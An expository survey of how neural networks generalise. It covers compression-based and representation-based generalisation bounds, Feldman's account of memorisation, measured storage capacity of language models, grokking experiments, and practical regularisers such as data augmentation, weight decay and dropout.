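The words in a text depend on one another, so they don't count as independent examples. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore treated each document as one example. Their loss was the average number of bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word and costs $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave it. This loss has no upper limit, which the bound requires. They solved this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all $V$ tokens:

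$$(1-\alpha)\,p(\text{token}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}$$

No token can then cost more than $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. With about 50,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the maximum is about 19 bits.

They trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch, using a short list $w$ as before and a second technique that restricts how each weight matrix can change. For the version with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The bound on the share of wrongly predicted tokens was 96.4%. On held-out text, the compressible model averaged 10.53 bits per token. An ordinary GPT-2 of the same size averaged only 4.35, but its bound was vacuous. The compressible model often produced ungrammatical text, so the guarantee covers a far worse model than people would want to use.

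Little evidence supports the paper's claim that larger models have better bounds. Across five sizes up to 849 million parameters, the bounds on bits per token were 12.12, 11.96, 11.95, 12.10 and 12.01. The bounds on wrongly predicted tokens show no clear trend, although the researchers tuned the larger models less thoroughly.

Later in 2024, members of the same group obtained non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 2. They counted tokens instead of documents, which gave them far more data points and let them compress the models much less, so the certified models could write fluent text. Their guarantee is narrower, because it covers new continuations of contexts in the training data but not entirely new documents.

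### Limits on what a bound can do

In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that proofs based on uniform convergence can fail even when the learner generalises almost perfectly. These proofs bound the difference between training error and true error for all the relevant classifiers at once.

A small version of their argument uses 100 training examples with labels $y = \pm 1$. Each input consists of one informative number, $0.05y$, and 100,000 random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/100,000. The learner multiplies each input by its label and adds up the results to get its weights. One step of gradient descent from zero gives the same weights, up to scale. On a new input, the informative number contributes $100 \times 0.05^2 = 0.25$ towards the correct answer and the random numbers add or subtract about 0.03, so the classifier is practically never wrong.

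Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, and changing nothing else, gives a training set exactly as likely as the original. But the old weights contain a copy of each example's original noise, which now contributes about −1. The total is about −0.75, so the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong.

A uniform-convergence bound has to hold for typical training sets and every classifier that training typically produces. It therefore has to cover this combination of training set and classifier, where the true error is almost 0% and the sample error is 100%. The finite-class and prior-weighted bounds allow the same margin whether the true error is above or below the sample error, so neither can certify this classifier. Deleting the 100,000 noise weights would leave a classifier with a single weight, which makes no errors and is easy to certify. The need to compress networks before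 certifying them may have a similar cause. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a ReLU network trained on artificial data.

In 2023, Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved more broadly that when a network is overparameterised, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. Given a training set and a network that fits it, the data could have come from a source for which the network is right on all unseen inputs, or from one for which it does no better than chance. The bound is the same in both cases, so it must be badly off in at least one. A bound can still be tight on photographs, but only if it relies on an assumption that suits photographs.

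### Measures that come without a guarantee

Even a vacuous bound might be useful if it rose and fell with the true error. In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this idea for more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with different settings. Several measures based on the size of the weights moved in the opposite direction to the error, while some based on flatness did comparatively well. Zhang and Louis point out that such comparisons often check only whether a measure and the test error move in the same direction, not how much each changes.

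They tested the measures differently, by changing a training setting that hardly affects the test error and checking whether the measure stayed the same. One of the main measures they tested was the path norm, which multiplies the sizes of the weights along each route from input to output and combines the results over all routes. It was a strong candidate because it doesn't change when one layer is rescaled and the next layer is adjusted to cancel the effect.

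They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with training sets of different sizes. Using SGD with a step size of 0.01, the path norm started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With the optimiser Adam and the same step size, it was close to 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam and a step size of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of about 10,000. The test error was similar in all three cases. In another experiment, they replaced more and more labels with wrong ones, and a tenfold change in Adam's step size reversed whether the path norm rose or fell as the number of wrong labels grew.

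Normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside many modern networks, are one source of this fragility because they cancel any overall change in the size of the weights feeding into them. Zhang and Louis proved that, for such networks, two training schedules can produce the same classifier at every step while the weights grow enormously under only one of them. A measure that depends on the size of the weights then differs by orders of magnitude between the two schedules, although the predictions are identical.

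Optimisers affect which solution training finds, so one could argue that a measure should respond to the choice of optimiser. Zhang and Louis accept this where the predictions change. They object to large swings in the measure when the predictions and the test error stay almost the same.

Other measures were stable but uninformative. One PAC-Bayes measure barely changed with the optimiser, but took nearly the same value on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. The measure that performed best in the tests was a bound based on the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training set. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to weights that fit perfectly, the PAC-Bayes penalty is exactly the logarithm of one over this probability. The bound was fairly tight and ranked the three datasets correctly. But it describes guess-and-check training, not SGD, and in practice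 researchers estimate it with a Gaussian process, which does not learn features. It therefore can't explain why one optimiser generalises better than another.

### A bound from the representation

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use representations instead of weights. An image's representation is the vector of features that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer, and they ask whether images of the same class have representations that lie close together.

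As in five-fold cross-validation, they divide the training set into five parts, or folds, and for each fold $j$ they train an extra network $f_j$ on the other four, using the same recipe as for the main network $f$. They also build a nearest-neighbour classifier $h_j$, which finds the training images whose representations in $f_j$ are closest to that of a new image and takes a majority vote of their labels. If $h_j$ gives the right label, $f_j$ agrees with $h_j$, and $f$ agrees with $f_j$, then $f$ must be right too. So whenever $f$ is wrong, at least one of these conditions fails, and

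$$P[f(X) \neq Y] \;\leq\; P[h_j(X) \neq Y] + P[h_j(X) \neq f_j(X)] + P[f_j(X) \neq f(X)]$$

The first term is the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier. The second is how often it disagrees with its own network. The third is how much the network's predictions change when a fifth of the training data is missing. The researchers estimate the first two terms on the held-out fold and the third on test images without their labels. They then raise each estimate to allow for chance, using the relative-entropy formula. The result applies to the unmodified network $f$, without added noise or compression.

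For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the bound was 12.4% and the test error was 4.3%. The paper gives the three terms as 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. These appear to be the raw estimates, since they add up to only 8.7% and the allowance for chance raises the sum to about 11.7%. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture had a bound of 44.6% and a test error of 19.4%. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 had a vacuous bound of 95.5%, although they classified more than half of the test images correctly.

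The method becomes simpler when the representation comes from a network trained on other data, because only the nearest-neighbour term remains. With features from DINOv2, a large vision model, the nearest-neighbour classifier had an error of 20.9% on ImageNet, against a bound of 23.1%. Göring and colleagues also report bounds for ImageNetV2, where the classifier used labelled ImageNetV2 images as its neighbours and they tested it on other images from the same set. These bounds therefore cover new images from the ImageNetV2 source but not a shift from one source to another, although the researchers describe them as extending to distribution shift.

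A separate test suggests why PAC-Bayes bounds can be loose. Göring and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and added random noise to all its weights. At one noise level, the network's accuracy fell to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier using its noisy representation still reached 84%. The output layer seems to be the part most sensitive to noise, and this sensitivity loosens a bound that relies on noisy weights.

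### Double descent in the output layer

Göring and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, with 0%, 10% or 20% label noise. The nearest-neighbour error fell steadily as the networks widened. Disagreement between the nearest-neighbour classifier and the network rose to a sharp peak near the interpolation threshold, then fell sharply. These results suggest that the representation keeps improving with width, and that test error peaks because the output layer uses the representation poorly near the threshold.

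This experiment measured the first two terms directly on the test set and left out the third, so it is a diagnosis and not a guarantee. The result may also have arisen because a vote among up to 21 neighbours averages out wrong labels, which is known to flatten the peak. Replacing the output layer with a regularised linear classifier, trained on the same representations, would help to show whether the peak comes from the output layer itself or would appear with any method that fits noisy labels exactly.

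### Destroying generalisation on purpose

To test whether the arrangement of classes in the representation causes generalisation, Göring and colleagues interfered with it. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits, and added a penalty to the loss. For every pair of training images $i$ and $j$ with the same label, it penalises

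$$\left(\frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\|r_i\|\,\|r_j\|}\right)^2$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the feature vectors of the two images in a hidden layer. The penalty is smallest when images of the same class have feature vectors at right angles. It puts no direct restriction on the network's outputs, so the network can still fit every label.

Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from random guessing and the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse along with it. The same happened with four different nonlinear functions in the hidden units, although each network was trained from only one random seed.

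The experiment shows that changing the representation can push the same architecture and optimiser from generalising to memorising. It gives weaker support to the claim that local class structure is *the* cause of generalisation. The penalty acts on every hidden layer and stops the network from using any feature shared by images of a class, so it may damage more than the distances between neighbours. The nearest-neighbour term is also an error rate on held-out images, so it is not very surprising that it gets worse when test error does.

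### Why not simply use a test set?

A test set certifies a network better than any of these bounds. With 430 errors on 10,000 test images, the relative-entropy formula puts the true error of the ResNet-50 below about 4.8% with 95% confidence. The 12.4% bound needs five extra networks and the same 10,000 images without their labels. The nearest-neighbour step itself loosens the guarantee, because Göring and colleagues could have measured the error of $f_j$ directly on its held-out fold and added only the third term.

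A bound computed entirely from training data would still be useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set any aside, but the main reason to want one is explanation. A test set shows that the error is low, but not why. A compression bound with a prior chosen in advance proves that a short description is enough to keep the error below a certain level. The closer that level is to the actual error, the more the bound explains, so 58.2% on CIFAR-10 is only a partial success. The 16.6% bound is hardly a success, because its prior was trained on the data. The bound of Göring and colleagues falls between these two, since it relies on held-out data but separates the error into parts that researchers can study and manipulate.

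Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is on its way, and call it "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. They would rather have theorists predict what usually happens than bound the worst case. For example, the regression formula of Hastie and colleagues predicts that just past the interpolation threshold, a larger model will do better than a smaller one. Upper bounds on the two models' errors could not predict this, because a model with a high bound can still have a low error.

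Such predictions need assumptions about the data and are not guaranteed to hold if those assumptions are wrong. They are much easier to refute than a loose bound, because an error well below the prediction counts against them as much as one well above it. So far the exact formulas cover simplified models. Göring and colleagues suggest that learning mechanics might explain how SGD places images of the same class close together. Their own bound measures this closeness but does not explain how it arises.

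## Can a network memorise and generalise at once?

A network can memorise and generalise at once. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels reproduced every wrong label and still classified many new photographs correctly. However, a penalty on the representation can turn a network that generalises into one that only memorises. To study networks that do both, researchers needed a definition of memorisation that applies to individual examples.

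Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of training example $i$ as the change in the network's chance of getting it right when training leaves that example out:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - P_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A(S)$ is the training procedure applied to the training set $S$, and $S \setminus i$ is the same set without example $i$. The probabilities are over random choices in training, such as the starting weights. An ordinary photograph of a cat has a value near 0, because the network can learn to classify it from the other cat photographs. A cat photograph labelled "truck" has a value near 1 if the network reproduces the label, because nothing else in the training set suggests that label.

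An example left out of training is like a test example, so the average memorisation over the training set equals the generalisation gap in expectation. For instance, the single-nearest-neighbour classifier with 10% wrong labels fits every training label and has a gap of 18 points. If we leave out a correctly labelled example, the classifier still gives it that label with probability 0.9, so the example's memorisation is 0.1. For a wrongly labelled example, it is 0.9. Nine in ten examples are correctly labelled, so the average is 0.18.

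### Why rare examples may need memorising

Work on benign overfitting explains why memorisation can be harmless, and Feldman argues that the best accuracy can require it. A class such as "bird" contains many subtypes, which differ in species and in whether the bird is photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, so many appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ examples.

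Suppose a learner can't classify a subtype until it has been trained on an example of it. Memorising the label of a subtype's only training example then improves predictions for the whole subtype. If the subtype makes up about $1/n$ of all images, this lowers the true error by about $1/n$. If the example is an outlier that will hardly ever recur, memorising it gains almost nothing. But the learner can't determine from a single example how common its subtype is, so it has to memorise the outliers too in order to benefit from the useful examples.

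Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. Let $\tau$ be the expected frequency of a subtype, given that it appears exactly once in the training set. On average, the true error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

$$\tau \times (\text{number of one-off training examples that the learner gets wrong})$$

Consider a training set of 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes, where the $i$-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau$ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their subtype. With ten equally common classes, a learner that can only guess the labels of these examples gets 90% of them wrong. It loses about 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, of accuracy when the best possible error is about 15%.

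The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a wrongly labelled example belongs to a common subtype, the other examples reveal the mistake and the learner should ignore the label. If the example is one of a kind, the learner can't tell a wrong label from a right one, so it should memorise the label as long as such labels are usually right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising wrong labels can make performance worse when there are many of them.

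If memorisation is useful, limiting it should reduce accuracy. Feldman cites networks trained with differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one example can affect the trained network. They reached 82.7% accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, compared with 92.8% for the same networks without the limit. This is only indirect evidence, because private training adds noise that may reduce accuracy in other ways.

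### Removing the memorised examples

Measuring memorisation exactly as defined would mean retraining without each example in turn, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated it with fewer runs. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, giving each network a random 70% of the training set. Each example was therefore left out of the training data for about 30% of the networks. They estimated how much an example was memorised by subtracting these networks' accuracy on it from the accuracy of the networks trained on it.

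About 32% of the ImageNet examples had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Those with the highest values were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. Training without the 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised examples therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though some had wrong labels. But the difference is small, and unusual images might be useful for reasons other than memorisation.

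More specifically, the theory predicts that a memorised example helps mainly with the few new images that resemble it. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%, which explains nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, covering 2.9% of its test images, and MNIST, whose digits vary much less, had only 35.

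Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the datasets. The pairs with the strongest effects were almost always near-copies, which are common in CIFAR-100, or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs were similar images from different series. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts its results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

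Feldman and Zhang also tried to save time by training one network on all of CIFAR-100, freezing its representation, and retraining only the output layer on random subsets. With this method, 38 examples had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen representation already placed the unusual images close to others of their class, so leaving one out when retraining the output layer made little difference. Most of the memorisation must therefore happen in the layers that compute the representation.

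### Rules and facts

Feldman argues that memorisation improves predictions on new inputs, but people also want networks to remember some things for their own sake. A network that forms past tenses, for example, can get "jumped" from "jump" by a rule but has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a simple task that requires a network to both learn a rule and memorise facts, in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*.

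Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$, its label follows a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of these numbers. With probability $\varepsilon$, the label is set by a coin toss, and the researchers call it a fact. The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts, so during training they are the same as label noise. Unlike ordinary label noise, they count towards the score, which combines the learner's errors on new inputs that follow the rule with the share of training facts it gets wrong.

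A linear classifier does badly on one score or the other, since even the weights of the true rule get half of the facts wrong. Kernel methods have more capacity. The ones in this analysis correspond to infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random. Farné and colleagues show that, for large $d$, only two properties of the kernel matter, so one can write the similarity of two inputs as

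$$K = a\rho + b\rho^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{x \cdot x'}{d}$$

$\rho$ is about 1 for an input compared with itself, but close to zero for two different random inputs, which makes $\rho^2$ negligible. The first term therefore captures the rule, while the second lets the network memorise each training example with little effect on its other predictions.

With squared-error loss and a given $a$, the error on new inputs depends on $b$ and the strength of regularisation, $\lambda$, only through their sum. Both keep random labels from distorting the rule, but a larger $b$ does this by storing the facts separately, and a larger $\lambda$ by fitting them less closely. The best value of the sum is

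$$b + \lambda = a\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

or $0.94a$ when 10% of the labels are facts. The table applies the paper's equations to this case, with about 2.2 training examples per input dimension. "Tuned" means the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest error on the rule.

| Learner | $b/a$ | Rule error, $\lambda$ near 0 | Facts wrong, $\lambda$ near 0 | Rule error, tuned | Facts wrong, tuned |
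|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 22.9% | 20% | 20.8% | 24% |
| Kernel for S-shaped (erf) units | 0.09 | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 17% |
| Kernel for ReLU units | 0.36 | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Best-balanced kernel | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Kernel with a large $b$ | 3 | 21.4% | 0% | 21.4% | 0% |

With spare capacity, a learner can recall every fact and lose little or no accuracy on the rule. It loses none with the best-balanced kernel, because $b$ takes the place of regularisation. Someone who tuned $\lambda$ for test error alone would see no difference between the first four learners, even though the linear one fails to recall a quarter of the facts.

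The lowest error any method could achieve here is 20.1%. With more data, these kernel methods fall further behind the best possible error, because their error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n/d}$ while the best possible error shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. With the hinge loss, no kernel achieves its lowest rule error and perfect recall at the same time.

Farné and colleagues then built a similar task from CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 automobiles with random labels, in a training set of 6,144 images. They trained convolutional networks without regularisation, froze the representations, and refitted the output layer with different amounts of regularisation. With a random, untrained representation, the output layer that was best at telling cats from dogs got a substantial share of the facts wrong. A trained two-layer network did better on both tasks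 but still showed some trade-off between them. With a four-layer network of similar size, the output layer with the lowest test error got every fact right.

Learned features can therefore remove a trade-off that remains with fixed features. The researchers don't claim that depth alone is responsible. The image task may also be easier in one respect, because automobiles look nothing like cats and dogs, whereas an input in the mathematical model gives no indication of whether its label is a fact.

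### How much can a language model store?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation as the number of bits by which a model shortens a description of its training data. They first trained small GPT-2-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and carried 11 bits, so each sequence carried 704 bits. The sequences contain no pattern, so any information a model stores about them is memorised.

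The amount of information the models stored rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of about 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower limits, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

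Other set-ups give lower numbers. Morris and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of around 2 bits per parameter. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise a random answer to each input. Storage capacity seems to depend on the architecture, task and training, but all these estimates are far below the 32 bits per parameter that the finite-class bound allows for.

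Real text has patterns, so Morris and colleagues counted information as memorised only if a reference model, trained on much more text, could not supply it. Test loss rose to a peak as the dataset approached the model's capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, test loss fell quickly and the model memorised less of each text. The researchers suggest that when a model can't store every text separately, it has to share information between texts, which leads to generalisation. They call this change "grokking", although the term usually refers to a change during training rather than one that happens as the dataset grows.

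When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. When it was large and had no duplicates, they completed training sequences about as often as unseen ones, so these successes came from generalisation.

Morris and colleagues consider a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each token it was trained on, so it can't have memorised most of its training text. It could still have memorised particular passages, especially ones that appear many times, which is how some models can reproduce whole benchmarks.

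### Grokking

In most experiments, networks learn patterns first and memorise exceptions later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained on small tables of arithmetic memorised the examples first and learned the pattern later. One task was division modulo 97, where 3/2 is 50 because 2 × 50 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn how the symbols were related from the equations. The network, a transformer with about 400,000 parameters, trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations.

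Training accuracy was close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved until 100,000 steps, then rose to nearly 100% by about a million. Anyone who had stopped training after 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorised.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. In another task, the network had to combine permutations of five objects. When it trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing each percentage point of the table from the training data increased the steps needed to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rose almost together. On some tables, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the allotted time, even with 95% of the equations.

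### What the network learns during the delay

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay. The network places the numbers on circles, so that addition becomes rotation, and does this at five frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For inputs $a$ and $b$ it

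1. represents each number by the sine and cosine of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$,
2. combines these into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, using identities such as $\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$,
3. gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on the sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies.

At the correct answer every cosine is 1, so the five frequencies sum to 5. One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. For an answer that is off by 8, the cosine is 0.998 at $k = 14$ but −0.99 at $k = 35$, and the sum over all five frequencies is 1.4.

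To check that the network uses this method, the researchers removed parts of its output. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They then tracked the method during training. The network memorised its training set in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method gradually took shape, with no visible change in training or test loss. Test loss then fell suddenly as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. The network had therefore been learning the general method gradually before its accuracy jumped, and for part of the delay it contained both solutions.

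### Competing explanations

Weight decay encourages grokking. In the experiments of Power and colleagues, networks needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other changes to training, and the networks of Nanda and colleagues never generalised without some form of regularisation. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues offered an explanation based on efficiency. Memorising requires larger weights for every extra example, while a general method needs the same weights however many examples it covers. With enough data, the general method needs smaller weights than memorising does, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. They predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on too few examples, and that near the critical amount of data a network would generalise only partly. *Understanding AI from the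 Inside* (2026), a review, reports that experiments confirmed both effects.

*Omnigrok* (2022) emphasises the size of the starting weights. Large weights make it easy to fit the training set in ways that don't generalise, and shrinking them to a better size takes time. According to one review, researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights.

Weight decay can't be essential to grokking, because Power and colleagues didn't use any in their million-step run. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that groks without it. Even when this model has almost learned the true pattern, its remaining fit to irrelevant features can delay good test accuracy, particularly near the interpolation threshold. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) similarly links long delays to having only just enough data to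 generalise.

Song and Ye treat grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long transformers of different sizes took to memorise random answers and to learn modular division. Memorising took about $12e^{11.1f}$ passes through the data, where $f$ is the ratio of the information in the random answers to the model's capacity. This gives around 3,100 passes at $f = 0.5$ but only 37 at $f = 0.1$. Larger models therefore memorise much faster, while their time to generalise falls less steeply with size.

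Small models generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Consistent grokking began roughly at the size where memorising became faster than generalising, though the match was not exact. The measurements also implied that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, where the tables are larger. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

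These explanations mostly complement one another. The race explains why memorisation can come first, and the efficiency argument explains why the general method eventually replaces it. It is less clear why the delay can be so long, a question that *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes as unanswered by earlier work.

### Does grokking occur in ordinary training?

These experiments are unusual in using a small dataset that follows an exact rule, with barely enough examples and thousands of passes through them. *Omnigrok* reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and required a slightly non-standard set-up. Language models usually process most of their training text only about once.

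Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low, and measured generalisation by benchmark accuracy after light fine-tuning. When they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off, which they call "local grokking". The model as a whole did not begin to generalise at a single moment.

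The evidence is weak for two reasons. Low loss on a text doesn't show memorisation in the leave-one-out sense, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that loss can level off before the model has seen the text. They also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to consistently get them right, so the grouping itself partly produces a sharp rise in accuracy within each group.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise that study for having no validation set and for fine-tuning the model before testing it. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and tested whether the models preferred correct sentences, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", to incorrect ones like "Raymond is selling this sketches". They then split the test items by whether the key phrase ("this sketch" or "this sketches")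 had appeared word for word in the training text.

On five kinds of grammar, their main model reached 80% accuracy first on the phrases it had seen, and 100 to 900 steps later on the others. Splitting the phrases at random into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce these delays. But only six of the 67 available grammar tests passed the researchers' filters, and one of the six showed no delay. The researchers excluded many of the others because the models learned them too early or not at all. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier whether or not the model had memorised them.

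The delays are also short, and they occurred when the models had not fitted their training data. Neither study found a network like the one Power and colleagues saw, which for most of its training had almost perfect training accuracy but could barely generalise.

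## What narrows the gap in practice?

People who train networks worry about memorisation only if it causes more mistakes on new inputs. Extra data gives a network more to learn from, weight decay changes which solutions training reaches, and the choice of architecture can rule some solutions out. Which method will help depends on what is going wrong, and people usually diagnose this by plotting training and validation error while the network trains.

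### Reading the curves

Take three networks, each tested after 20 and after 100 passes through its training set (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Training error, 20 passes | Validation error, 20 passes | Training error, 100 passes | Validation error, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32% | 33% | 30% | 31% |
| B | 6% | 14% | 0.5% | 19% |
| C | 6% | 14% | 0% | 11% |

Network A underfits. It has almost no gap to close, so it probably needs more parameters, a better architecture or a better optimiser. Network B overfits. It kept improving on its training set while getting worse on new images, so stopping early, regularising or collecting more data could all help.

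Network C's gap also grew, from 8 points to 11, but only because training error fell faster than validation error. Stopping at 20 passes because the gap was widening would have lost three points of accuracy, so a widening gap is a reason to act only when validation error has stopped falling.

Validation loss can rise while validation error falls. Suppose a network already misclassifies a photograph, and further training lowers the probability it gives the correct class from 0.1 to 0.001. The loss on that photograph rises from 2.3 to 6.9, but the number of mistakes stays the same.

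### More data, real and altered

More training examples narrow the gap because chance patterns in the sample average out, but each added example helps less. Loss often falls with the number of training examples $n$ roughly as $E + B/n^\beta$, where $E$ is the loss that remains however much data is used. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) fitted this curve to language models trained on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens of web text and found $\beta$ between 0.23 and 0.24. At that rate, halving the part of the loss above $E$ takes 18 to 20 times as much text.

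On 200 million tokens, the standard recipe reached a loss of 3.75, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2.4% for the correct next token. According to the fitted curve, 2.29 times as much text would lower the loss to 3.43 and raise that probability to 3.2%. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that the exponents of such curves are not universal, and that the power-law form may be an artefact of how researchers fit them.

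Data augmentation gives the network a different version of each image in each pass, which makes individual images harder to memorise. *Deep AutoAugment* (2022) lists results for a wide residual network with and without AutoAugment, a set of alterations chosen by a search algorithm. AutoAugment raised test accuracy from 96.1% to 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.2% to 82.9% on CIFAR-100.

In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 networks on parts of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and calculated how many extra unaltered photographs would have given the same accuracy as augmentation. With 50,000 photographs, a policy that draws at random from 14 kinds of alteration was worth about 100,000 more. Its value fell quickly as the dataset grew, because some of the altered pictures look unlike real ones. Mirroring was worth less on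 small datasets but kept helping up to about 350,000 photographs.

Much of the benefit of altering training photographs comes from variety. Replacing each photograph with one fixed altered copy lowered accuracy under the 14-alteration policy, while using two or four altered copies of each gave large gains.

### Weight decay, dropout and early stopping

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

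$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. With a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.0005$, a weight that the gradient never pushes loses 63% of its size in 20,000 steps. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) compares averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10. Weight decay raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 93.40% to 94.76%. It raised that of a plain fully connected network only from 58.88% to 58.95%, which could easily be chance.

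D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, propose that weight decay helps by stopping the weights from growing, which keeps the training loss from approaching zero. The gradients then stay noisy, and the noise steers training towards solutions whose outputs change little when the weights change. They also found evidence against the more obvious explanation, that small weights make for simple functions. Some of their networks ended with the same training loss and the same total weight size but different test errors, and only networks that had started with large steps reached the lowest errors. Their experiments support the noise conjecture, but it may not cover every case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, found that the mechanism depends on the optimiser and the architecture.

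Dropout sets a new random subset of features to zero at each training step and keeps them all at test time. Suppose a network could recognise one training photograph by a combination of five features. With a dropout rate of 0.5, all five are present in only one step in 32 on average, so the network does better by relying on features that are useful on their own. In the random-label study, dropout and weight decay together added about five percentage points of test accuracy on ImageNet.

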